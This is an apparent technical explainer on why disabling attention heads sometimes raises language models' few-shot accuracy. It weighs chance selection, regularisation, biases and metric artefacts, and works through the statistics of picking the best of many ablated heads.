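# Why disrupting an attention head can raise few-shot accuracy: regularisation, removed biases or chance

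## Few-shot prompting, attention heads and what it means to perturb one

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, units that gather information from earlier tokens and pass it on. To learn what a head does, researchers often switch it off and test the model, which usually gets worse at something. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that matter most to abilities such as mathematics and coding. Switching off a handful of these heads substantially lowered accuracy on the matching task and left other abilities largely intact.

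Sometimes accuracy goes up instead. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) switched off at most three of the 576 heads in SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Its score on arithmetic questions not used to choose the heads rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. They made no other changes to the model and did no further training. There are several possible explanations for the improvement. Most of the relevant experiments used open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to larger models.

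### How a few-shot prompt yields an answer

Few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, means giving a model a task through a handful of worked examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its label. The prompt below has four demonstrations for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews are invented, but the wording around them is a template from *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2024), which used it with SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews.

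```
Review: Warm, funny and beautifully acted.
Do you think the review is positive or negative? positive
Review: I checked my watch every ten minutes.
Do you think the review is positive or negative? negative
Review: The script sinks a promising idea.
Do you think the review is positive or negative? negative
Review: Her best performance in years.
Do you think the review is positive or negative? positive
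Review: The plot is thin, but I left smiling.
Do you think the review is positive or negative?
```

At the end of this text the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The experimenter ignores all of them except the scores of the label words and takes the label with the highest one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{\text{positive},\, \text{negative}\}} \text{logit}(y).$$

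With two labels, the answer depends on the margin $M$, which is the score of "positive" minus the score of "negative". The answer is "positive" when $M$ is above zero, so accuracy depends only on the sign of $M$. If the right answer is "positive", margins of −0.1 and −5 are both errors, but adding 0.2 to each corrects only the first.

This makes few-shot accuracy unstable. When Chang and colleagues added a single space after each review in the template above, the average accuracy of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, rose from 50.6% (about what guessing would give) to 72.7%.

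### What a head adds

A transformer keeps a vector at every token position, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately. Later components take the accumulated total as input.

A head compares a query vector, computed from the current position, with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns the comparisons into weights that are positive and sum to 1. The head then averages the value vectors of those positions using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, write the output of one head, for all positions at once, as

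$$A\,(X W_V)\,W_O, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d/H}} + \text{mask}\right),$$

where $X$ stacks the layer's input vectors, $d$ is their width, $H$ is the number of heads in the layer, and the mask blocks tokens that come later in the text. Heads in the same layer work independently, and the layer's attention output is simply their sum.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. After "A B … A", for example, it raises the score of B. When Olsson and colleagues knocked these heads out of small models, the models gained much less from earlier context.

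### Splitting the label scores into contributions

Since components only add to the residual stream, the final state is a sum with one term per component. SmolLM3 has 36 layers of 16 heads, so its sum has 613 terms, with 576 from the heads, 36 from the MLPs and one from the initial encoding. To get the logits, the model normalises this final state and multiplies it by an output matrix $U$ with one row per vocabulary token.

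The multiplication by $U$ distributes over a sum, but the normalisation does not. Llama, for example, uses RMSNorm, which divides the state $x$ by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned number:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The divisor depends on all the terms together. In one dimension with $\gamma = 1$, RMSNorm turns 3 into 1, 1 into 1, and 3 + 1 into 1 as well, so the normalised parts add up to 2 while the normalised whole is 1. Chang and colleagues avoid this by running the model as usual, recording the divisor for the complete state, and then treating it as a constant. Writing $z_j$ for the term from component $j$ and $\hat\gamma = \gamma / \text{RMS}(\sum_j z_j)$,

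$$\text{logits} = \sum_j U\,(z_j \odot \hat\gamma) = \sum_j g_j.$$

Here $g_j$ is the direct contribution of component $j$, meaning the part of the final scores that the component adds without going through later components. The equation is exact for the run that supplied the divisor, but changing one of the terms also changes the true divisor.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) skips this step, giving the same kind of decomposition while "ignoring layer normalization". It then splits each head's contribution by the token position it came from. In a few-shot prompt, this split would show how much of a label's score came from each demonstration.

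In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much the frozen divisor matters in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. For each head, they subtracted its output from the final state, once with the divisor frozen and once with the normalisation recomputed. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two estimates of the head's effect on the correct token's logit differed on average by 49% of the size of the effect. In a version they had fine-tuned to run without normalisation, the difference was zero.

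A discrepancy of that size is serious for anyone measuring how strongly a head moves one logit. It matters much less for accuracy. The RMSNorm divisor is a single positive number that all labels share, so recomputing it stretches or shrinks the margin and cannot flip its sign. (GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, a variant that also adds a constant vector after dividing, and there a flip is possible.)

The margin splits in the same way as the logits. If $\delta_j$ is the "positive" entry of $g_j$ minus its "negative" entry, then $M = \sum_j \delta_j$. One can also treat each component as a small classifier that predicts whichever label it pushes towards, and compute its accuracy. Chang and colleagues did this for the SST-2 template with and without the extra space. The components' accuracies in the two cases had a correlation of 0.72, even though the full model's accuracy differed by 22 points. When the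 components behave fairly similarly but their sum gives different results, removing a few of them from the sum could plausibly help.

### Ways to perturb a head

A perturbation is any deliberate change to a component at inference, that is, while the trained model is producing answers. It helps to think of a head's output on an input $x$ as a constant plus a varying part,

$$o(x) = \bar{o} + \big(o(x) - \bar{o}\big),$$

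where $\bar{o}$ is the head's average output over some set of inputs.

Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, which removes both parts. Nguyen and colleagues do this at every token position, just before the output matrix, and leave all other parameters unchanged. In a few-shot prompt, those positions include the demonstrations, so later components also lose whatever the head wrote there. Zero is not a neutral value, because later components were trained with $\bar{o}$ present in the residual stream, and removing it can produce a state unlike those that occurred in training.

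Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its mean, $\bar{o}$. The output no longer depends on the input, but any constant push towards one label remains, so comparing mean with zero ablation can help separate a constant preference from an input-dependent one. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies mean ablation to heads in a model that places digits in a grid. Those heads lower the scores of digits already present in a given row or column, and the paper reports the average change in the scores of illegal placements under ablation. The choice of inputs to average over matters because an average over positive reviews alone would still carry information about the label.

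Resample ablation, the main method in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), replaces a head's output with the one it produced on a different text. This keeps the output's usual size and variety but removes its connection to the current input.

Rescaling multiplies the head's output by a number $w$. A value of 1 changes nothing, 0 is zero ablation, a value between 0 and 1 weakens the head, and a negative value reverses its output. Unless $w$ is 0, the output still varies with the input. Chang and colleagues apply a related method to the direct contributions $g_j$. They start with $w_j = 1$ for every component and learn new values from a few labelled examples, so the scores become $\sum_j w_j\, g_j$.

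Noise on activations adds new random numbers to the head's output each time the model runs. If the noise has mean zero, it leaves the head's direct contribution unchanged on average, but its effects through later nonlinear components may not average out. Small amounts of noise mostly change answers whose margins were already close to zero.

An experimenter can instead add noise to the head's weight matrices, typically drawing it once and keeping it fixed. This produces a slightly different head that makes the same errors whenever it receives the same input. Noise in $W_Q$ or $W_K$ shifts where the head attends, while noise in $W_V$ or $W_O$ alters what it writes. Either sort of noise, if small, leaves most of the original computation intact.

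### Deleting a contribution and removing a head

Deleting $g_j$ from the sum after the run has finished leaves every other term alone. Removing the head during the run changes what later components receive, and they respond. For a model with RMSNorm, zero-ablating head $h$ turns the margin $M$ into

$$M' = \kappa\,\Big(M - \delta_h + \sum_{k\ \text{after}\ h} \Delta\delta_k\Big), \qquad \kappa > 0,$$

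where $\kappa$ is the old divisor over the new one and $\Delta\delta_k$ is the change in what a later component $k$ contributes, measured with the old divisor. Deleting the direct contribution gives only the first two terms in the brackets.

The third term can be large. Rushing and Nanda measured it, together with the effect of the divisor, on Pythia-1B (an open model with a billion parameters) over a million tokens of its training data. For many heads, replacing the output lowered the logit of the correct next token by less than the head had directly added. For instance, a head may add 0.5 to that logit, yet replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, because changes downstream make up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair. It varies a great deal from token to token, and sometimes it exceeds the head's original contribution, so the correct token ends up with a higher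 score than before. An accuracy gain from switching off a head might therefore come from how later components react, and have little to do with any harm in the head's own output.

Some self-repair, possibly 30% according to Rushing and Nanda, comes from the divisor alone. Removing a head tends to shrink the final state, which shrinks the divisor and inflates all the remaining scores. They checked one head of the smaller Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head's direct effect was greatest. Zero ablation shrank the divisor on all of these tokens, and mean ablation did so on 98.75%. In an RMSNorm model, this share of the repair is just $\kappa$, which cannot change an answer.

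Using few-shot prompting, Chang and colleagues ranked the components of Llama-2-7B by the accuracy of their individual direct contributions and switched off the worst 50, about 5% of the total, while the model ran. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 72.6% on AGNews, which asks for the topic of a news item, and from 34.4% to 35.7% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. It fell from 75.8% to 72.3% on SST-2 and from 68.9% to 65.4% on RTE, another inference test. The gains are also small compared with the variation between prompts, which had a standard deviation of about 20 points for the intact model on AGNews. Removing the best 50 had a much larger effect, reducing AGNews accuracy to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. Direct contributions therefore identify the components a task needs fairly well, but are a much weaker guide to the ones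 whose removal would help.

### The explanations to be tested

Removing a head corrects an answer when $M$ had the wrong sign and $M'$ has the right one. Accuracy rises when the removal corrects more answers than it makes wrong, and there are six main explanations for why it might.

- Chance: with hundreds of heads to try and a limited number of questions, removing some head or other will happen to correct more answers than it spoils.
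- Regularisation: the disruption works like the constraints and noise that engineers normally apply in training, which make a model fit less closely and generalise better.
- Label bias: the head pushes towards one label whatever the input, and without it the margins sit more evenly around zero.
- Position bias: the head favours whatever stands at a certain place in the prompt, such as the label of the last demonstration or the first option in a list.
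- A copying shortcut: the head promotes a label that it copies from the demonstrations, a rule that often gives the right answer and fails when copying and the task come apart.
- Another task: the head does useful work elsewhere that interferes with this task, so removing it helps here and does damage there.

These explanations can be true together. An induction head that copies the last demonstration's label has a position bias and follows a copying shortcut, and the same copying may be what the model needs when a task requires repeating a name exactly. Chance can add to any of the other explanations. An experimenter who tries several hundred heads and keeps the best one will tend to pick a head whose removal really helps and, by chance, helps more than usual on the questions used to choose it.

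## Whether the gains are real: chance, selection and the choice of metric

Suppose that switching off any one head changes ten answers out of a hundred, and that each change is as likely to correct a mistake as to create one, so that no head has a real effect on accuracy. The chance that all ten changes are corrections is 1 in 1,024. If an experimenter tries 576 heads and they behave independently, there is a 43% chance that switching off at least one of them raises accuracy by ten points. An experimenter who reports only that head will seem to have found a large improvement.

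### The error in an accuracy difference

The intact model and the model with a head removed answer the same $n$ questions. Let $D_i$ be 1 if the removal corrects the answer to question $i$, −1 if it spoils a right answer, and 0 if it does neither. If the removal corrects $b$ answers and spoils $c$, the accuracy gain is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

The square of $D_i$ is 1 whenever the removal changes the correctness of an answer, so the average of the squares is $d = (b+c)/n$, the share of questions whose correctness changes. The variance of $D_i$ is therefore $d - \Delta^2$. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from having only $n$ questions, is

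$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where the approximation holds as long as $\Delta^2$ is much smaller than $d$.

Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the standard error of the paired comparison. It is therefore more precise than a comparison that treats the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions. For a model that is right 75% of the time on 2,000 questions, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. If removing the head changes 10% of the outcomes, the paired standard error is 0.7 points.

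The matching significance test uses only the changed answers. It gives the probability that $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as $b$ to $c$. With many changed answers, this amounts to measuring the gain in standard errors, $z = (b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$.

### The best of several hundred heads

With $d$ at 10%, the standard error is 3.2 points on 100 questions and 0.7 points on 2,000. If 576 heads have no true effect and independent errors, the best head will still show an average gain of about 10 points on 100 questions, or 2.2 points on 2,000. This is because the largest of 576 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Using more questions reduces this gain much more than testing fewer heads does, since even ten times as many heads would only raise the 3.1 to about 3.7.

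Real heads are not independent, though. A removal can only correct an answer that was wrong and can only spoil one that was right, so when two removals both change the correctness of the same question, they must change it in the same direction. If neither head has a true effect, both change a share $d$ of the questions, and a share $q$ changes under either removal, then the correlation between their measured gains is

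$$\rho = \frac{q}{d}.$$

This overlap could be large, because removing almost any head can change the answer to a question whose margin is close to zero. If every pair of heads has the same correlation $\rho$, the expected lead of the best head is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the expected lead of the best of 576 heads on 2,000 questions would be about 1.5 points instead of 2.2.

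The shared part of the error remains, however, and shifts the measured effect of every head in the same direction. If the intact model happens to get most of its borderline questions wrong on a particular set, removing heads will generally look beneficial on that set, whichever heads are chosen.

Heads also differ in how many answers they change, and this works in the opposite direction. Suppose 20 heads each change 40% of the outcomes and the other 556 change 1%. On 2,000 questions, the best of the 20 disruptive heads will show a gain of about 2.6 points by luck, against 0.7 for the best of the quiet ones. If all 576 heads changed the average share, 2.4%, the best would show only 1.1 points. So a search for the largest gain is biased towards the heads that disturb the model most. (In practice, a removal that changes 40% of the outcomes will often do real harm as well, because a model that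 is mostly right has more right answers to lose.)

Searching over combinations of heads makes the problem worse. Under the same assumptions as before, with $d$ at 10% and independent heads, the three largest chance gains add up to about 8.4 standard errors. If those three heads mostly change the answers to different questions, switching them all off together will show a gain of nearly 6 points on 2,000 questions, even though none of them affects the model's underlying accuracy.

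### What held-out questions correct

All of this inflation comes from measuring the gain on the questions that picked the heads. On fresh questions the expected gain of a useless head is zero, however lucky it was before. A head that really helps will usually keep part of its gain. If true effects vary between heads with a standard deviation of $\tau$ around zero, and both these effects and the errors are roughly normal, then a head with measured gain $g$ has an expected true gain of

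$$g \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}.$$

With $\tau$ at 0.5 points and a standard error of 0.7, a 3-point gain from disrupting a head on the discovery set should shrink to about 1 point on held-out questions.

An experiment on images shows this kind of shrinkage. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They weakened each of its 144 heads in turn by cutting the head's attention weights on the parts of the picture to a tenth and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. They measured mean recall, which averages how often the right picture appears among the top 1, top 5 and top 10 search results. On a validation set of 1,000 image–text pairs, weakening the single head that helped most raised mean recall from 79.9 to 81.1. They then weakened together all the heads that had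 each raised it when weakened alone. Mean recall rose by 2.6 points on the validation set used to choose the heads, but by only 1.5 points on a separate test set, from 81.1 to 82.6. The test gain was a little over half the validation gain, which suggests that some of the improvement was real and that selection exaggerated it. CLIP isn't a few-shot language model, so the result illustrates the statistics but can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in few-shot prompting.

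A held-out set helps only if the experimenter measures the final accuracy on it. Chang and colleagues, for example, picked their best single components on the test set, so the accuracies of those components include the full inflation from selection.

### The Capability Enhancement Localization experiments

Nguyen and colleagues ask whether a given model and task have a small set of heads whose removal improves performance, a question they call Capability Enhancement Localization. They tested three open models with about 3 billion parameters each: SmolLM3 and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which have 576 heads each, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 672. The benchmarks were Arithmetic (short calculations), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) and MBPP (writing short Python programs).

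For each model and benchmark, a two-stage search on a discovery set selected the heads to ablate. The first stage zero-ablated every head on its own and kept the ten with the largest gains. The second stage tried every pair and triple from those ten, a further 165 trials, and selected the best single head, pair or triple. Ties went to the option that turned fewer right answers wrong. With the choice fixed, the ablated and intact models were compared on the held-out set.

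The discovery sets had 2,000 questions, except for MBPP, which had 374. The held-out sets had 1,000 questions for Arithmetic, 3,270 for BoolQ, 10,042 for HellaSwag and 500 for MBPP. No question appeared in both. This separation matters because a search over hundreds of heads, and then over triples of them, could produce several points of gain on the discovery set by luck alone.

The table gives the held-out accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues report. The last two columns are calculations from those accuracies.

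| Model | Benchmark | Intact | Ablated | Gain (points) | Net extra right answers | Smallest possible gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 70.40% | 83.50% | +13.10 | 131 | 6.1 |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 82.57% | 84.92% | +2.35 | 77 | 2.4 |
| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 75.75% | 77.05% | +1.29 | 130 | 1.9 |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 50.40% | 52.00% | +1.60 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic | 89.50% | 90.90% | +1.40 | 14 | 1.0 |
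| Qwen2.5-3B | BoolQ | 80.21% | 82.35% | +2.14 | 70 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HellaSwag | 75.02% | 76.66% | +1.63 | 164 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MBPP | 60.40% | 62.20% | +1.80 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 68.00% | 74.30% | +6.30 | 63 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BoolQ | 78.72% | 81.25% | +2.54 | 83 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HellaSwag | 71.64% | 73.78% | +2.14 | 215 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MBPP | 47.80% | 53.00% | +5.20 | 26 | 1.2 |

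The paper reports neither confidence intervals nor $d$, but the accuracies limit how large $d$ can be. On Arithmetic, the intact SmolLM3 got 296 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so the ablation can't have corrected more than 296 answers. Since the net gain was 131, it can't have spoiled more than 165. In that extreme case, 461 answers changed and the gain is $131/\sqrt{461}$, or 6.1 standard errors. Any other split with the same net gain involves fewer changes and makes the gain more significant, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation for this result.

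The last column repeats the calculation for the other results, under the very pessimistic assumption that each ablation corrected every mistake of the intact model and spoiled almost as many right answers. Even so, seven of the twelve gains exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. SmolLM3's gain on HellaSwag falls just short, but it would be about 4 standard errors if $d$ were a more typical 10%.

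The small MBPP gains are less certain. SmolLM3's gain of 1.6 points is a net gain of eight problems out of 500. The two-sided p-value is about 0.008 if the ablation fixed eight programs and broke none, but about 0.27 if it fixed 24 and broke 16. A split like 24–16 seems quite possible, because a program is a long output and a small disturbance early on can lead to a different program. Qwen's gain of nine problems has the same weakness. Its gain on Arithmetic is also doubtful. If 37 answers improved and 23 got worse, the p-value would be about 0.09. Llama's gain of 26 problems on MBPP is significant as long as the ablation changed the outcome on no more than about a third of the 500.

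All twelve gains are positive. If every true effect were zero and each result were equally likely to come out positive or negative, this would happen once in 4,096 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the three models answered the same questions and their errors may be correlated. The shared sign is also weak evidence for the three doubtful gains (Qwen on Arithmetic, and SmolLM3 and Qwen on MBPP). If the nine stronger gains were real and these three reflected no true effect, all three would still come out positive one time in eight.

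So chance selection does not explain most of these gains, but it is less clear what does. Nguyen and colleagues describe the stability of the chosen heads and their gains across different discovery samples as "insufficiently characterized". The held-out test shows that the chosen heads work on new questions, but not that another 2,000 discovery questions would lead to the same heads. If they led to quite different heads with similar gains, it would be hard to argue that the original ones had a special defect. The paper also doesn't compare the chosen heads with random ones. It proves that training can create a head whose removal helps one task and harms another, but only in a simplified model, and it does not claim that this explains the gains in the table.

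The paper gives neither the prompt format nor the number of demonstrations, so it is unclear whether any of the twelve gains is a few-shot result. The missing format also makes the largest gain, SmolLM3's, harder to interpret. The model may have calculated better without those heads, or it may have written its answers more often in a form that the scoring program accepts.

### Scores that improve when the model gets worse

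Some gains would reappear on any number of fresh questions and still mislead, because the metric rewards the wrong thing. The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues is open to this problem. They use "in-context learning" in a broader sense than few-shot prompting, to mean that a model predicts later tokens of a text better than earlier ones. Their score is

$$S = L_{500} - L_{50},$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the $t$-th token. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so lower is better. A more negative $S$ means that the model gains more from the text between the two positions. In the models with more than one layer, $S$ settles at about −0.4 during training.

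If removing a head raises the loss at token 50 by $u$ and the loss at token 500 by $v$, the score (the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50) changes by $v - u$. When $u$ is larger than $v$, the score falls, which would be read as more in-context learning, although the model now predicts both tokens worse. For instance, if a removal raises the losses from 3.0 and 2.6 to 3.3 and 2.8, the score goes from −0.4 to −0.5. This could easily happen with a head that does ordinary work such as tracking grammar, if the model can make up for its absence better when it has 500 tokens of context.

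Olsson and colleagues found evidence that the score depends little on the general quality of a model's predictions. It was about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The large model was better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Both of the losses used in the score were therefore lower by a similar amount, so the difference between them was almost the same.

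Olsson and colleagues used the same measure to find that small models gain less from earlier context without their induction heads. In a six-layer model with MLPs, however, removing one induction head had the opposite effect, which they list as an unexplained curiosity. The score alone doesn't show whether the model without this head predicted the 500th token better or the 50th token worse. Finding out would require looking at the two losses separately.

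A few-shot experiment has the same problem if it measures the benefit of demonstrations as few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy (accuracy without demonstrations). If removing a head lowers zero-shot accuracy from 60% to 50% and few-shot accuracy from 75% to 70%, the apparent benefit grows from 15 points to 20. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by reporting plain accuracy.

### The effects of all the other heads

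To judge whether a winning head stands out, it helps to know what happens with every other head. Suppose an experimenter removes each head in turn and records the gains on one set of questions. If all heads change a similar share of outcomes, the variance of the measured gains across heads should be roughly

$$\tau^2 + (1-\rho)\,\frac{d}{n},$$

where $\tau$ is again the spread of the true effects. If the measured variance is no larger than the second term, there is no evidence that the heads differ at all. The first stage of the search by Nguyen and colleagues must have produced 576 or 672 such gains for each model and benchmark, and publishing them would allow this check. The paper reports only the final choices.

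Early work on a much larger model could not measure heads one by one. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They used 14 datasets, with zero, one or five demonstrations. Evaluating the model again for each head would have cost too much, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

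$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|A_h^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|,$$

where $A_h$ is the output of the head and $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood-based objective for the right answer. The expression inside the bars is a first-order estimate of how much $\mathcal{L}$ would change if the head's output shrank to zero.

The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so a head gets a high importance score if it strongly pushes the model towards either wrong or right answers. Bansal and colleagues removed heads from the bottom of this ranking, 10% at a time, so the heads they removed had little influence in either direction. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. This suggests that most heads in OPT-66B have small effects on these tasks. Selecting the best head by trial and error is most misleading when most effects are small.

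Zero-shot accuracy did rise on two of the datasets, WSC (which tests what a pronoun refers to) and CB (an inference task), after 70% of the heads were removed. Bansal and colleagues call these results oddities, and it would be unwise to make more of them, because 14 datasets, three numbers of demonstrations and pruning in steps of 10% give several hundred accuracies, some of which would rise by luck. Both rises also occurred without demonstrations, so they aren't gains in few-shot accuracy.

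They did test OPT-66B's 64 MLPs one at a time. On WSC and on MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, removing a single MLP could raise or lower accuracy by as much as 20 points. An MLP is far larger than a head, so these figures don't carry over to heads, but they show how widely the effect of removing a single component can vary on particular datasets.

Heads chosen with zero-shot prompts may not be the right ones for five-shot prompts, and vice versa. Across the 14 tasks, the rank correlation between the zero-shot and five-shot importance rankings averaged only 0.37, so there was some overlap in which heads mattered, but it was limited.

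More direct evidence on few-shot prompting comes from Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*. They gave models eight demonstrations of a classification task and zero-ablated a group of heads they believed were important. For comparison, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from each layer. Across five models and three ways of choosing the demonstrations, random removal lowered average accuracy in nine of the 15 comparisons and raised it in six.

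Most of the rises were small compared with the variation between random draws of heads, but the largest was not. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 3 model given demonstrations that included the correct label, accuracy rose from 77.3% to an average of 81.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between draws. If the draws were roughly normally distributed, more than nine in ten random choices of heads would have beaten the intact model.

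No one selected these heads for their gains, so the best-of-many arithmetic does not apply. But Cho and colleagues tested this model on only one dataset, SST-2, and compared all the random draws with the same accuracy figure for the intact model. If the intact model happened to get an unusual number of borderline reviews wrong, nearly every removal would appear to raise accuracy. The metric may also contribute, because they counted an answer as right only if the correct label had the highest score in the entire vocabulary. Removing heads could therefore raise accuracy by making the model produce a label word more often, without making it any better at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Whatever the cause, a four-point gain from removing a chosen head in this setting would be no larger than the gain from removing heads picked at random.

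## Regularisation: what it means and whether it can act at inference

In machine learning, regularisation normally means a change to training. An optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training examples, and a constraint or added noise keeps the model from fitting those examples too closely.

A weight penalty, for instance, replaces the training loss $L(w)$ with

$$L(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

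where $w$ now stands for all the weights of the model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimiser then keeps a weight large only if this reduces the loss by enough to outweigh the penalty. Dropout sets a random selection of activations to zero at each training step, which discourages the model from depending on any one of them. Both methods work by changing which weights the optimiser ends up with.

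Nothing like this can happen after training. Suppose a model could settle in either of two minima of the loss. The first has a loss of 0.10 but is narrow, so adding noise raises the average loss there to 0.14. The second has a loss of 0.12 but is wide, so the same noise raises it only to 0.125. Training without noise favours the narrow minimum, while training with noise favours the wide one, which may also generalise better. But adding the noise to a finished model in the narrow minimum only raises its loss from 0.10 to 0.14.

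In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared adding noise during fine-tuning with adding it only at inference. They fine-tuned two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to write stories, tested them on two benchmarks, and had other language models score quality out of 100. NEFTune, an existing method that adds noise to the token embeddings during fine-tuning, raised quality by 1.7 to 5.0 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding noise only at inference, to the ordinarily fine-tuned models, lowered quality by 3.2 to 6.5 points. The inference noise differed from NEFTune's in affecting only a few special tokens, but the two had opposite effects in all four comparisons.

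Inference noise can help a model that has learned to use it. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned models with noise and several good answers to each prompt. Removing the noise from these models at inference lowered their scores by 2.1 to 5.6 points. Xu and colleagues argue that the models had learned to treat the noise as a signal for choosing between answers. An experimenter who disrupts a head in a standard open model can't assume that the model has had this kind of training.

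### Three looser meanings

People also use "regularisation" more loosely for effects that don't require training, such as shrinking a component's influence, averaging over many perturbed copies of a model, or discarding noisy detail.

To see when shrinking helps, let $L(a)$ be the average loss on the task when the experimenter rescales a head's output by $a$. The loss after zero ablation is then, to second order,

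$$L(0) \approx L(1) - L'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(1).$$

When $L'(1)$ is positive, the head is too strong for this task, and weakening it slightly will lower the loss. Removing it completely helps only if $L'(1)$ is also larger than half of $L''(1)$. A weight penalty also shrinks weights, but the optimiser determines which ones shrink and adjusts all the others to compensate.

Averaging works because different copies of a model make different mistakes. If each copy is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among 51 copies is right about 93% of the time. Real copies share many of their errors, so averaging helps less. Switching off a head gives a single altered model, so averaging can't explain why that model's accuracy rises.

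Discarding noisy detail fits the removal of a head better. Suppose the rest of the model produces a margin for the right answer with mean 1 and variance 1, and a head adds independent noise with mean 0 and variance 0.5. If both are normally distributed, accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{1.5})$, or 79%, with the head and $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, without it, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. On this account the head is the source of the noise, so adding more noise to its output should make the model worse.

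### The average effect of random noise

Now add a vector $e$ of random numbers to the weights, with each entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. To second order, the loss becomes

$$L(w+e) \approx L(w) + g^\top e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e,$$

where the gradient $g$ holds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe its curvature.

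On average the term $g^\top e$ is zero, because every entry of $e$ has mean zero. The last term contains products $H_{ij}e_ie_j$. These average to zero when $i$ and $j$ differ and to $s^2H_{ii}$ when they are the same, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+e)] \approx L(w) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\text{tr}(H),$$

where the trace $\text{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $H$. Random noise therefore raises the average loss wherever this total curvature is positive, as it normally is at a minimum.

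Xu and colleagues use the same formula for noise added to embeddings during training. In training, the extra term acts as a penalty, which the optimiser can reduce by moving to weights where the loss is flatter. At inference no optimiser is running, so the extra term only adds to the loss.

### Why a single perturbation can still help

The formula gives an average over perturbations, and individual ones can do better. Pretraining minimises the average loss over a wide variety of text, and the resulting weights are unlikely to minimise the loss on each task. The gradient $g$ for a single task is therefore usually not zero, and small changes in some directions reduce that task's loss.

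The first-order change $g^\top e$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $s\lVert g\rVert$. If the curvature is spread over many directions, the second-order change will stay close to its average, $s^2\,\text{tr}(H)/2$. The loss then falls whenever the first-order change is below minus this amount, which has probability

$$P(\text{improvement}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{s\,\text{tr}(H)}{2\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

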